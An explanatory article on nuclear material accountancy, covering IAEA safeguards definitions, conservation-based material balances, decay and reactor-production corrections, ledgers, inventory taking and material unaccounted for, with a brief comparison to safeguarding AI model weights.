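# Nuclear material accountancy and why it depends on a conserved quantity

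## What nuclear accountancy is meant to detect

Nuclear material accountancy means keeping and checking measured accounts of how much uranium, plutonium or thorium is in a defined area, and how that amount changes. Plant operators keep the accounts, national authorities collect them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check them against their own measurements. If the accounts show more plutonium than can be found in the plant, someone has to explain the difference. Often the cause is a measurement error or powder left in a pipe, but the system is meant to detect cases where someone has stolen the material or a government has diverted it to make a bomb.

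### Fissile material

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, meaning isotopes whose nuclei can be split by neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. Isotopes are variants of one element that differ in mass. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei, and if enough material is packed closely enough, this chain reaction grows uncontrollably. The IAEA (2022) lists uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 as examples in its safeguards glossary. Uranium-238, by far the most common form of uranium, is not fissile.

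Almost none of this material occurs naturally in a usable state. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so an enrichment plant has to use the small difference in mass to concentrate the lighter isotope. Uranium containing 20% or more uranium-235 counts as high enriched uranium. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. To get it in quantity, a state has to irradiate uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, and then reprocess the spent fuel to separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste.

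Both routes need large, specialised and expensive plants, so obtaining the material is the hard step in making a bomb. Design knowledge is much less of a barrier than it was in 1945. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the key information on compressing a core by implosion was already in the open literature.

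Once a state has nuclear material, it may need little time to make finished weapon components from it. The IAEA's planning estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or high enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure oxides or other compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium (below 20% uranium-235). These estimates describe a worst case because they assume that the state has already built and tested every facility and every non-nuclear part. Inspectors care much more about a can of plutonium oxide than about a drum of natural uranium because the oxide could be turned into weapon components much sooner.

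Nuclear accounts include material that cannot be used in a weapon as it is, because it can be converted into material that can. An enrichment plant can turn natural uranium into weapon material, and a reactor can turn uranium-238 into plutonium-239 or thorium into uranium-233. The IAEA therefore distinguishes "direct use" material, which can go into an explosive without further enrichment or irradiation, from "indirect use" material, which needs one of those steps first.

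### What counts as diversion

Nuclear accountancy is meant to detect diversion. In safeguards, the word keeps its ordinary meaning of turning something to a different purpose, according to VCDNP (2022), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The purposes that are forbidden depend on the agreement. Most states that accept IAEA inspection do so under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The IAEA defines diversion under such an agreement as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, "or for purposes unknown".

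Because of that last phrase, inspectors who establish that plutonium is missing need not show where it went or prove that anyone meant to build a weapon with it. Some military uses are lawful, however. For example, a state may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, provided that it informs the IAEA, makes an arrangement with the agency, and does not use the material for explosives while it is outside safeguards.

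National regulators also apply the word "diversion" to individuals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* requires an American licensee that holds at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or contained uranium-235 to notify the regulator within one hour of discovering any loss, theft "or other unlawful diversion". In this wider sense, diversion occurs when a state, an operator or an individual removes nuclear material from its declared use.

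### Two accountants with different adversaries

The IAEA checks states, a role it has described as that of an "objective international auditor". The comparison is fair, except that the state being audited may be the one diverting material. A government that decides to do so can use the plant operator, the records and every other nuclear site in the country to hide it. The concealment methods that the IAEA plans for include falsified shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another facility during an inspection.

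National regulators are concerned with theft rather than diversion by a state. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian holders of nuclear material. Its accounting rules have to work against both outsiders and insiders who use their authorised access to steal or to help others steal. An insider knows the routines and may know which measurements nobody double-checks. But he normally has to fool his colleagues and employer, whereas a diverting state can order them to cooperate. The NRC describes the central strength of accounting as its ability to detect anomalies and, when there are no significant ones, to give assurance that the material is still present.

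The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that each state is legally responsible for protecting material from theft by terrorists, and that the IAEA has no authority over national security arrangements but helps when a state asks. This help includes advice, such as the IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015), a guide for facilities that focuses on insider threats.

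How small a loss the system must detect depends partly on the adversary. The NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) place a site in the top category once it holds 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium. The IAEA's corresponding planning figures are 8 kg and 25 kg. The NRC figures sort sites by how much they hold, while the IAEA figures set the size of loss that inspections should detect, but a regulator worried about thieves is still concerned about smaller amounts.

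### The standard agreement

Nearly everything the IAEA does in this field is based on its model text *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists cite by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is the template for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they promise not to acquire such weapons. Paragraph 28 sets the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection.

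Paragraph 29 then makes accountancy the basic method of safeguards and gives containment and surveillance a supporting role. Containment and surveillance are the seals, cameras and barriers that show whether anyone has touched or moved material since its last measurement. Paragraph 30 accordingly calls for inspectors to state the material unaccounted for (the gap between what the books show and what the stocktaking finds) in each accounting area and period, with its limits of accuracy. The technical conclusion of an inspection is therefore a quantity with a margin of error, which somebody still has to interpret.

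The text also requires every state to run its own system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, and requires the IAEA to make full use of that system and avoid duplicating its work. This saves a great deal of money, but it also means that inspectors begin with books compiled by the party they are checking. Paragraph 7 therefore requires the IAEA's verification to include independent measurements and observations. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, the Board may report the matter under the IAEA's Statute, even without proof of diversion.

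### How much, and how soon

"Significant quantities" and "timely" had to be defined numerically before anyone could plan an inspection. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for unavoidable losses in processing and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction.

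The timeliness goals were target times for detecting an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in a short time. The material balance over the whole period between stocktakings is used to detect a protracted diversion, in which small removals add up to a significant quantity. The quantities below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary, and the goals come from the 2001 edition.

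| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (under 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg | One month; three months if irradiated |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month; three months if irradiated |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month; three months if irradiated |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium | One year |
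| Thorium | 20 t | One year |

The uranium figures refer to the uranium-235 in the material. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%. In power-reactor fuel enriched to 4%, the 75 kg figure corresponds to nearly two tonnes of uranium.

The goals follow the conversion times only loosely. One month is longer than the one to three weeks that the IAEA estimates for turning plutonium oxide into weapon components, and much longer than the seven to ten days for metal. A state that had everything else ready could in principle finish the components between two monthly inspections. The goals in the table applied unless the IAEA had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, in which case longer intervals were acceptable. The agency has since moved to a separate inspection plan for each state,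 with its own performance targets.

Critics have long held that the quantities are too high. Cochran and Paine pointed out that the Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and estimated that the same design with 3 kg would still have yielded a kiloton, so they wanted the plutonium figure cut from 8 kg to 1 kg. The IAEA replied that repeated reviews, which weighed weapons technology and the cost of safeguards among other factors, had not justified a change. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cochran and Paine reprint, an IAEA spokesman conceded in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, and said that its member states set the benchmarks. Cost is probably the main obstacle to lowering them. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that halving the plutonium figure to 4 kg, which the US Department of Energy uses, would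 require inspections about twice as often. The 8 kg figure is best read as a planning figure that governments have agreed to pay for, and enough plutonium for a bomb could be missing even if the total is below it.

### Items and bulk material

How hard it is to notice a missing 8 kg depends heavily on the physical form of the material. The IAEA distinguishes between item form and bulk form. Material in item form consists of individually identifiable units, such as numbered drums or fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor). Material in bulk form is a liquid, a gas, a powder, or a large number of small pieces that nobody tracks individually. A person could count fuel pellets, but they are bulk material when the accounts don't identify each one.

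Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, where the inspector counts the items, reads their serial numbers, uses instruments to check that their contents match the labels, and makes sure that nobody has opened them. If the books list 200 assemblies and the pond holds 199, one is missing, and the inspector can see this without statistics. The main worry is that someone has replaced an item with a convincing fake.

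Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk, as do conversion plants, which change its chemical form. Operators there weigh containers, sample solutions and estimate how much material has stuck to the inside of the equipment. Each figure carries some error, and a discrepancy at the end of the year may be only the sum of these errors. Cochran and Paine give the example of a small fuel plant that processes about 700 kg of plutonium a year. One significant quantity is little more than 1% of that flow, so the measurement error has to be smaller than that for operators to detect its loss from the accounts.

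The same atoms pass back and forth between countable items and bulk material. Uranium arrives at an enrichment plant in numbered cylinders, goes through the process as a gas, becomes powder and then pellets at the fabrication plant, and leaves that plant sealed in assemblies that stay intact through their time in the reactor. If the state reprocesses the spent fuel, the plant cuts up and dissolves the assemblies, and the plutonium they contained is then held in a tank. Accountancy involves the most work at bulk plants, and its results are least certain there.

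### The interest from AI

People concerned with AI security have taken an interest in this system because of model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with this file and suitable hardware can run the model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, but running a stolen copy takes far fewer. Both nuclear adversaries have a counterpart here. An employee with access might take the weights out of the company, and a government might sign an agreement on AI and break it in secret, which is the worry behind proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, chose the nuclear case because verification in both fields has to restrain governments as well as companies, protect sensitive information, withstand well-resourced adversaries and check nationwide inventories of items with civilian and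 military uses. The inventories Baker has in mind are of AI chips, which an inspector can count much as he counts fuel assemblies, whereas anyone who can read a weights file can copy it and leave the original in place.

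## What is conserved, and the known exceptions

Chemical processing does not change the amount of plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid, extracts the plutonium with a solvent and converts it into an oxide powder. These steps change which atoms the plutonium is bonded to, but it remains plutonium. An atom's element depends on the number of protons in its nucleus (94 for plutonium, 92 for uranium), and chemical reactions affect only the electrons around the nucleus. All the plutonium that enters the plant must therefore either still be inside or have left.

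A material's weight can differ from the weight of the element it contains. A kilogram of plutonium dioxide contains about 0.88 kg of plutonium, and the powder can grow heavier by absorbing moisture while the amount of plutonium stays the same. States therefore report grams of contained plutonium to the IAEA.

Material that enters a well-defined box "cannot simply disappear", according to Avenhaus's *Material Accountability* (1977), a monograph that applies the method to metals and pollutants as well as nuclear material. Mints and alcohol producers kept accounts on this basis long before the nuclear industry existed. Pillay's *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (1989), a Los Alamos training manual, gives the same principle as an equation: the change in stock equals what came in minus what went out.

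A practical advantage is that nobody has to follow what happens inside the box. Avenhaus illustrates this with a puzzle about two bottles, one of red wine and one with the same amount of white. Someone moves a spoonful of red into the white, stirs it, and moves a spoonful of the mixture back. The puzzle is whether there is now more red wine in the white bottle or more white wine in the red. The amounts are equal, however well the mixture was stirred. Both bottles are as full as they were at the start, so an equal amount of white must have replaced the red missing from the red bottle.

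### Two balances in an enrichment plant

An enrichment plant sorts the isotopes of one element, so its operator can keep a balance for uranium-235 as well as one for uranium as a whole. Let F be the mass of uranium in the feed, P the mass in the enriched product, and W the mass in the depleted remainder, which the industry calls tails. Let xF, xP and xW be the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither makes nor destroys uranium atoms of any kind, so two equations hold at once:

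Uranium: F = P + W

Uranium-235: F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

Putting F − P in place of W in the uranium-235 equation gives the feed that a given product requires, a formula derived in MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a class handout:

F = P × (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 kg of product enriched to 4.5%. Most reactors need fuel at 3–5%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. With natural feed at 0.711% and tails at 0.25%, the formula gives 1,000 × 4.25 / 0.461, or about 9,219 kg of feed. That leaves about 8,219 kg of tails.

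| Stream | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 9,219 kg | 0.711% | 65.5 kg |
| Product | 1,000 kg | 4.5% | 45.0 kg |
| Tails | 8,219 kg | 0.25% | 20.5 kg |

The uranium-235 balance is needed because the total uranium balance can close even after a theft. If someone replaced the 1,000 kg of product with 1,000 kg of natural uranium, total uranium would be unchanged, but the uranium-235 balance would be short by about 38 kg, roughly half of the IAEA's significant quantity for low enriched uranium.

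The amount of uranium in a category such as "natural" or "low enriched" is not conserved. In the example, 9,219 kg leaves the natural uranium account, 1,000 kg enters the low enriched account and 8,219 kg enters the depleted account. Under the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), states have to report such changes of category even though no material has crossed the plant's boundary. Alternatively, they can agree with the IAEA to keep a single account for all uranium, and then report grams of total and fissile uranium whatever the enrichment.

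### Reactors make plutonium and consume uranium

Nuclear reactions change the nucleus, so they don't conserve the amount of each element as chemical processes do. When a uranium-238 nucleus in a reactor captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239. Two beta decays, each turning a neutron into a proton, then convert it to plutonium-239. Other uranium and plutonium atoms split into lighter elements such as caesium and strontium.

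Fission converts only about a thousandth of an atom's mass into energy, but the whole atom drops out of the accounts because its fragments are neither uranium nor plutonium. The IAEA calls the plutonium gained "nuclear production" and the material lost, whether to fission in a reactor or to radioactive decay in storage, "nuclear loss".

Operators calculate both figures, starting from the heat the reactor has produced. Roughly one gram of material fissions for every megawatt of heat sustained for a day, so a large power reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat consumes about 3 kg a day. Operators then use computer codes to calculate which isotopes have fissioned and how much plutonium has formed. The IAEA therefore counts the relationship between plutonium produced and power generated as source data for the accounts, along with weights and chemical analyses.

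*Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (Bulaevskaya and Bernstein, 2010) reports that the core of a Californian power reactor held about 2,834 kg of uranium-235, 82,912 kg of uranium-238, 225 kg of plutonium-239 and 21 kg of plutonium-241 at the start of a fuel cycle. Eight kilograms is about 3% of the plutonium in those two isotopes, so even a small percentage error in the calculation matters.

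The calculation also depends on the operator's statements about the starting fuel and the power level, so Bulaevskaya and Bernstein looked for an independent check. Fission products emit antineutrinos, particles that pass easily through shielding. As plutonium takes over from uranium-235 as fuel, the rate counted by a detector near the reactor falls by about 10% over an 18-month cycle at constant power. They simulated replacing ten partly used assemblies with fresh ones, which removed 73 kg of plutonium-239. Their test detected the change within 90 days with 95% probability, at a 5% false alarm rate. The test is a useful check on whether the reactor is running as declared, but 73 kg is about nine significant quantities, and the count also depends on the reactor's power. Because inspectors at reactors mostly count assemblies, the plutonium figure for the spent fuel remains a calculation, usually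 until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel.

### Plutonium that decays in storage

Plutonium in a locked store also decreases through radioactive decay. Most of its isotopes decay slowly, and 100 kg of plutonium-239 loses only about 3 grams a year. Plutonium-241 is the important exception, with a half-life of 14.35 years according to the IAEA. The fraction that decays in t years is 1 − 2^(−t/14.35), or about 4.7% in one year. If 100 kg of plutonium contains 10 kg of this isotope, about 0.47 kg will have decayed after a year and 3.8 kg after ten years, which is nearly half a significant quantity.

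When plutonium-241 in a can decays into americium-241, the can's weight barely changes. Americium may be usable in a nuclear explosive, but the IAEA's founding Statute does not list it as nuclear material, so the operator has to write the decayed atoms out of the plutonium account even though they are still in the can. The IAEA monitors separated americium under a different scheme.

Physicists know the decay rate well enough for this purpose. According to an IAEA evaluation, some published measurements of the half-life differ by 1% or more, and differences in the chemical form of the samples could not fully explain the discrepancies. For the 100 kg in the example, a 1% error in the half-life changes the yearly correction by about 5 grams.

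Japan publishes these corrections. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Office for Atomic Energy Policy, lists a nuclear loss of 0.5 kg at the country's reprocessing plants in 2025, separately from the 3.2 kg that was unaccounted for. At the fuel fabrication plant, the nuclear loss was 1.8 kg, and the measured stock was 0.5 kg above the book figure. Without the correction for decay, that surplus would have appeared as a shortfall of 1.3 kg.

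Larger stocks need larger corrections for decay. The plutonium that Japan keeps in the United Kingdom fell from 21,713 kg to 21,693 kg during 2025, and its fissile part fell by almost the same amount, as expected if the fissile isotope plutonium-241 was decaying. An accountant who did not know about decay would have had to treat those 20 kg, more than two significant quantities, as missing.

Between 1977 and 2002, Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, measured 206 kg less plutonium in incoming fuel than reactor operators had calculated was there. A paper published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission attributes 29 kg of the gap to plutonium that decayed after the fuel left the reactor and before it was measured at Tokai. Accountants had corrected the comparison for such decay since 1994, but nobody had calculated it for the earlier years.

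*Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (Japan Times, 2003) reported that the government had accounted for most of the rest, with 106 kg in highly radioactive liquid waste and 12 kg probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes. That left 59 kg. The science ministry cited the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor makes, and said that the IAEA had endorsed its findings. The remainder is under 1% of the 6.9 tonnes that Tokai had extracted, which is good for a reactor calculation, but it is still more than seven significant quantities. Correcting for production in a reactor is harder than correcting for decay, because any error in the calculation appears in the accounts as plutonium that never existed or that nobody expected.

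### Known sources and sinks

These exceptions show that accountancy needs less than strict conservation. It needs a quantity whose sources and sinks are all known and calculable. Avenhaus quotes the standard mathematical form of the conservation law, the continuity equation:

dr/dt + div(rV) = 0

Here r is the density of the material at a point, V is its velocity, and "div" measures how much more flows away from the point than towards it. The equation means that the amount at any point can change only because material flows in or out. For plutonium in a reactor or a store, a term s replaces the zero on the right. It is the rate at which nuclear reactions create plutonium minus the rate at which they destroy it. Strict conservation requires s to be zero, but an accountant only needs to be able to calculate it, much as a bank can reconcile an account that earns interest.

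A material balance fails if the amount created is unknown. Avenhaus mentions materials in waste streams that nobody can balance "in a natural way" because the plant itself generates them. One example is the oxygen-consuming pollution in a bottle factory's waste water. Plutonium is also created inside a plant, but physicists can predict how much from the amount of fuel and heat.

The accounts have a heading for every recognised way in which a plant's stock can change. Receipts and shipments are the obvious ones. The main remaining headings in the IAEA glossary mix physics with bookkeeping:

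| Entry | Effect on the books | What happens to the material |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear production | Increase | A reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium, or thorium into uranium-233 |
| Nuclear loss | Decrease | Atoms split or decay into something else |
| Measured discard | Decrease | The operator measures it and disposes of it in a form unfit for nuclear use |
| Transfer to retained waste | Decrease | It stays on site, but nobody can recover it for now |
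| Accidental gain | Increase | Someone comes across material that the books had missed, other than at a stocktaking |
| Other loss | Decrease | An accident destroys or disperses it, or someone steals it |
| Exemption or termination | Decrease | Nothing, but safeguards no longer apply to it |

Nuclear production and nuclear loss are the only entries for atoms that change into other atoms. Every other entry covers atoms that still exist, and records where they went or how the rules now treat them. A known theft is entered as "other loss", after which the balance closes again, because comparing the books with the stock is meant to find thefts that nobody has recorded.

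Material accountancy cannot detect plutonium that was never recorded. If a reactor operator irradiates undeclared uranium, the plutonium produced appears in no account, so removing it leaves no deficit. The IAEA therefore set two goals for its inspectors at a facility: to be able to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of declared material, and that nobody had secretly produced or separated weapon-usable material. Measuring the declared stock more precisely does not help with the second goal, so inspectors also have to check how the operator ran the plant.

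### The properties that accountancy uses

Besides known sources and sinks, the method relies on some features of matter so familiar that nuclear accountants rarely state them. One is that amounts can be added. Two kilograms of plutonium in a tank and three in a can make five, and the total is still five after someone combines them or divides them among ten bottles. Enrichment percentages cannot be added this way. Mixing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5% with a kilogram of natural uranium gives two kilograms at about 2.6%, so an accountant has to keep the books in grams of uranium-235.

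An item is also in one place at a time. If a cylinder has arrived at a fabrication plant, it can't still be at the enrichment plant, so one site's shipments should match another's receipts. A plant can hide a shortage by borrowing material from a neighbouring plant only if inspectors visit the two at different times. If they count both stocks at once, one of them will be short.

Stealing plutonium, unlike copying a file, leaves less behind. Someone who removes 8 kg from a store of 3,781 kg leaves 3,773 kg, whether he takes it all at once or in small amounts over a year. A thief can gain only what the store loses, so inspectors can look for the loss in the store, where they have access and records.

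## Material balance areas, inventories and the missing amount

An accountant can tell that 8 kg is missing from a store only by knowing what the store held earlier and what has gone in and out since. This requires a boundary, and the IAEA's standard agreement calls the space inside it a material balance area. The area may be inside or outside a plant, but the operator must be able to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer across the boundary and, whenever necessary, the stock inside. A workshop with an unmonitored drain would not qualify, because plutonium solution could leave without anyone measuring it.

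### Drawing the boundary

The state sends the IAEA the design of each plant, and the agency uses it to choose the areas. One criterion is that the size of an area should depend on how accurately the operator can close its balance. Measurement errors grow with the amount measured, so a loss that is obvious in the account of one workshop can be undetectable in the account of a whole site. Smaller areas also show roughly where a loss occurred.

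Every extra boundary, however, needs its own measurements. Walls, seals and cameras reduce this work. If a room has only one door and a camera covers it, the operator can concentrate measurements there. The IAEA can also merge several areas into one where this suits its verification needs. A state may ask for a special area around a commercially secret process step, so that inspectors can balance what enters against what leaves without studying the process.

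Most plants form a single material balance area, but for a fuel fabrication plant the IAEA's accounting handbook suggests three: a store for incoming material, the process area, and a store for finished fuel. The finished fuel is in countable items, and most of the uncertainty comes from the process area, where the material is loose. Keeping a separate account for the process area makes its balance more sensitive. It also means that disagreements with suppliers about how much material arrived affect only the incoming store's account.

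Reprocessing plants are harder to divide. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* describes a possible division into four areas:

| Area | What happens there | Reason for a separate account |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts and head end | Spent fuel arrives, and the operator cuts it up and dissolves it | Compares the reactor operator's figures with the plant's own |
| Main process | Solvents separate plutonium and uranium from the waste | Follows the changes in chemical form and composition |
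| Waste | The operator treats and stores residues | Waste is difficult to measure |
| Product | Separated plutonium and uranium await shipment | Keeps differences with customers apart from the rest of the plant |

Within each area, the IAEA and the state agree on key measurement points, where the material's form makes it possible to measure its flow or stock. Flow points are at the entrances and exits, including the exit for waste, and inventory points are where material is stored.

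The form of the material largely determines where these points can be. An operator cannot find the plutonium content of a spent fuel assembly by weighing it, because the plutonium is a small part of an intensely radioactive solid. Once acid has dissolved the fuel, the operator can measure the volume of solution in a tank and send a sample to the laboratory. If the tank holds 5,000 litres and the sample contains 2 grams of plutonium per litre, the tank contains 10 kg of plutonium.

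### A batch in the ledger

An imaginary plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide and forms a single material balance area. It starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium. Ten cans of oxide then arrive from a reprocessing plant, whose papers list their total plutonium content as 20.1 kg.

The ten cans make up one batch, the basic unit of the accounts. A batch is a portion of material described by a single set of measurements or specifications. It can be one item, several items or a quantity of loose powder. No two batches in an area may have the same name at the same time.

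The plant's ledger opens with the physical inventory, the result of the last stocktaking. The running total after each entry is this figure plus recorded increases minus recorded decreases. This total is called the book inventory, and it is the amount that should be in the plant.

| Event | Entry (kg of plutonium) | Book inventory (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | | 100.0 |
| Receipt, at the shipper's figure | +20.1 | 120.1 |
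| Shipper/receiver difference | −0.1 | 120.0 |
| Transfer from the store to the process line | none | 120.0 |
| Measured discard | −0.1 | 119.9 |
| Shipment of finished fuel | −19.4 | 100.5 |

The plant has to enter the shipper's figure first, even if it doubts that figure. Its staff then weigh the cans, take samples and arrive at 20.0 kg. The gap of 0.1 kg is a shipper/receiver difference, which is positive when the receiver measures less material than the shipper stated. The plant enters this difference as an adjustment on the day it establishes it, and leaves the original receipt unchanged. The IAEA can therefore match one site's recorded shipment with the other's recorded receipt, and still see that the two sites measured different amounts.

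Small differences are normal because the two sites use different scales and test different samples. Theft during transport would also cause a difference, so the plant has to investigate any significant one and may send the container back. If the plant recorded the shipper's figure instead of its own, the missing 0.1 kg would stay in its books and appear later as a loss inside the plant.

Power reactors normally have no shipper-receiver differences, because their operators accept the fuel maker's figures without measuring the fuel again. Differences can be much larger when spent fuel reaches a reprocessing plant, because the shipper's figure is calculated rather than measured. The 206 kg gap at Tokai was a difference of this kind.

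When workers move the powder from the store to the process line, the plant records the move internally, but the book inventory does not change and the state has no movement to report to the IAEA. If workers blend the powder with other material, the old batch may no longer exist, and the state reports the new batch structure.

Some plutonium ends up on gloves, wipes and filters. After measuring this plutonium, or estimating it from measurements, and disposing of it, the plant records the amount in its ledger as a measured discard, here 0.1 kg. Another 19.4 kg leaves in finished fuel assemblies, and 0.5 kg stays in the plant as rejected pellets and dust that can be recycled.

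Each entry needs a supporting document, such as a weighing record, a laboratory result or a delivery receipt, so that an auditor can trace any figure in the ledger back to the original measurement. This makes bookkeeping errors easier to find, but a ledger can be consistent even when some of the plutonium is missing, so someone also has to check what is in the plant.

### Counting what is there

The operator does this in a physical inventory taking, usually once a year. Well before the count, staff write a plan that sets out which areas to cover, who will do the work and when material must stop moving. They put containers where the inventory team can reach and read them, and group similar items so that inspectors can later choose a statistical sample from each group.

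The operator can clean out the process equipment completely, partly or not at all. For a complete clean-out, the operator stops feeding in material, processes what is already on the line and drains the vessels into containers or tanks where the contents can be measured. This gives the best inventory but takes time away from production. Without a clean-out, the operator has to measure or estimate the material while it is still in the process.

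Even a complete clean-out leaves some material, called hold-up, in pipes, filters, equipment and the surrounding work area. Replacing filters and cleaning equipment recovers part of it, but a layer on the inside of a fixed pipe may stay there until the plant is dismantled. The operator has to include hold-up in the inventory and mainly estimates it with models of the particular equipment. According to the IAEA, these estimates are less certain than ordinary accountancy measurements, so the operator should remove as much hold-up as possible before the count.

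The team then lists every item and its contents. A specimen list in the IAEA's handbook shows the arithmetic for a container of uranium dioxide:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Weigh the full container | 25,973 g |
| Subtract the weight of the empty container | 25,973 − 1,504 = 24,469 g |
| Multiply by the uranium content of the oxide, 87.20% | 21,337 g of uranium |
| Multiply by the enrichment, 2.9% | 619 g of uranium-235 |

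The scale gives only the weights. The uranium content and enrichment come from other measurements, and an error in either would affect the final result. The operator need not repeat all these measurements for every container. If someone has already measured a container and the state authority or the IAEA has sealed it, the plan can allow the team to accept the earlier value.

The team sticks a coloured label on each item it has counted so that nobody counts it twice, and the people who prepare a list should not be the ones who check it. The inventory also needs a cut-off time. It normally describes the stock at midnight, and the books treat any receipt or shipment that day as having happened before the count. If the ledger included a delivery that the count left out, the plant would appear to have lost it.

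Finally, staff reconcile the list with the ledger. A can that is in the ledger but missing from the list may be in another room, or someone may have misread its number. Staff correct such errors and add up the remaining entries to get the physical inventory. IAEA inspectors then do their own verification.

### The missing amount

Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the book inventory minus the physical inventory:

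MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the material balance period, which runs from one stocktaking to the next. X is the sum of the increases, Y is the sum of the decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end.

Suppose the imaginary plant processes forty batches like the one above during the year. The shippers' figures add up to 801 kg, but the plant measures 800 kg, so X is 800 once the plant has adjusted its books for the difference. It ships 776 kg in finished fuel and discards 4 kg, which makes Y 780. At the end of the year the inventory team finds 117 kg. The state would report the balance in this order:

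| Line | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 100 |
| Increases, at the shippers' figures | 801 |
| Decreases | 780 |
| Ending book inventory | 121 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | 1 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 120 |
| Ending physical inventory | 117 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

In the equation, 100 + 800 − 780 − 117 = +3 kg. The books show 3 kg more than the team found.

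The IAEA regards material unaccounted for (MUF) as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, and does not treat it by itself as evidence of diversion. Whether a MUF of 3 kg is surprisingly large depends on σMUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce.

The plant then closes the ledger by entering the 3 kg as MUF, and starts the next period with the 117 kg it found. The 3 kg is no longer in the book inventory, so next year's balance will not show it again. A plant could therefore lose 3 kg every year and still start each year with books that match its measured inventory. To account for this, the IAEA also looks at cumulative MUF, the sum over several periods.

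### Why items should balance and powder will not

In an area that contains only items, MUF should be zero. The IAEA's example ledger for a power reactor starts with 702 items. After deliveries, shipments and a correction for uranium consumed in the reactor, it shows 628 items containing 109,865,006 grams of uranium. The physical inventory matches both figures exactly.

The operator has carried the same figures for the 110 tonnes of uranium from one list to the next, adjusting them for the consumption calculated for the reactor, and nobody has weighed the uranium to the nearest gram. As long as every item is present and intact, the two totals agree, even if the figures for some items have been wrong since the fuel was made. A zero MUF therefore shows that all the items are present, but not that their recorded contents are correct. A non-zero MUF is a sign of a mistake or a missing item, and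 the operator should investigate it.

Bulk material has to be measured again at each stage because its form changes. The plutonium that arrived as powder leaves as pellets inside fuel rods, but some goes into waste drums and some stays in the equipment. The measurement errors almost never cancel exactly, so if a bulk plant reported a MUF of exactly zero every year, an inspector would have good reason to ask whether someone had adjusted the figures.

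Apart from measurement error, several ordinary events can push MUF up or down:

| What happened | Effect on MUF |
|---|---|
| Hold-up grew during the period, and the inventory left out the increase | Positive |
| Workers flushed out and measured hold-up that an earlier inventory had missed | Negative |
| Plutonium left in waste that nobody measured | Positive |
| A clerk forgot to enter a shipment | Positive |
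| A clerk forgot to enter a receipt | Negative |
| The inventory team counted a can twice | Negative |

Hold-up that the inventories omit affects the balance only if it changes between stocktakings. If both inventories omit 5 kg stuck in the pipes, the omissions cancel. In a new plant, material steadily coats the equipment, so the first few balances may well show losses even though nothing has left the building.

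A negative MUF means that the team found more material than the books record, although no plutonium has been created. Suppose the 3 kg missing from the imaginary plant was in a filter, and workers recover it the following year. If receipts and shipments are the same as before, the books will show 117 + 800 − 780 = 137 kg, while the team will find 140 kg. MUF will be −3 kg, and the cumulative MUF for the two years will be zero.

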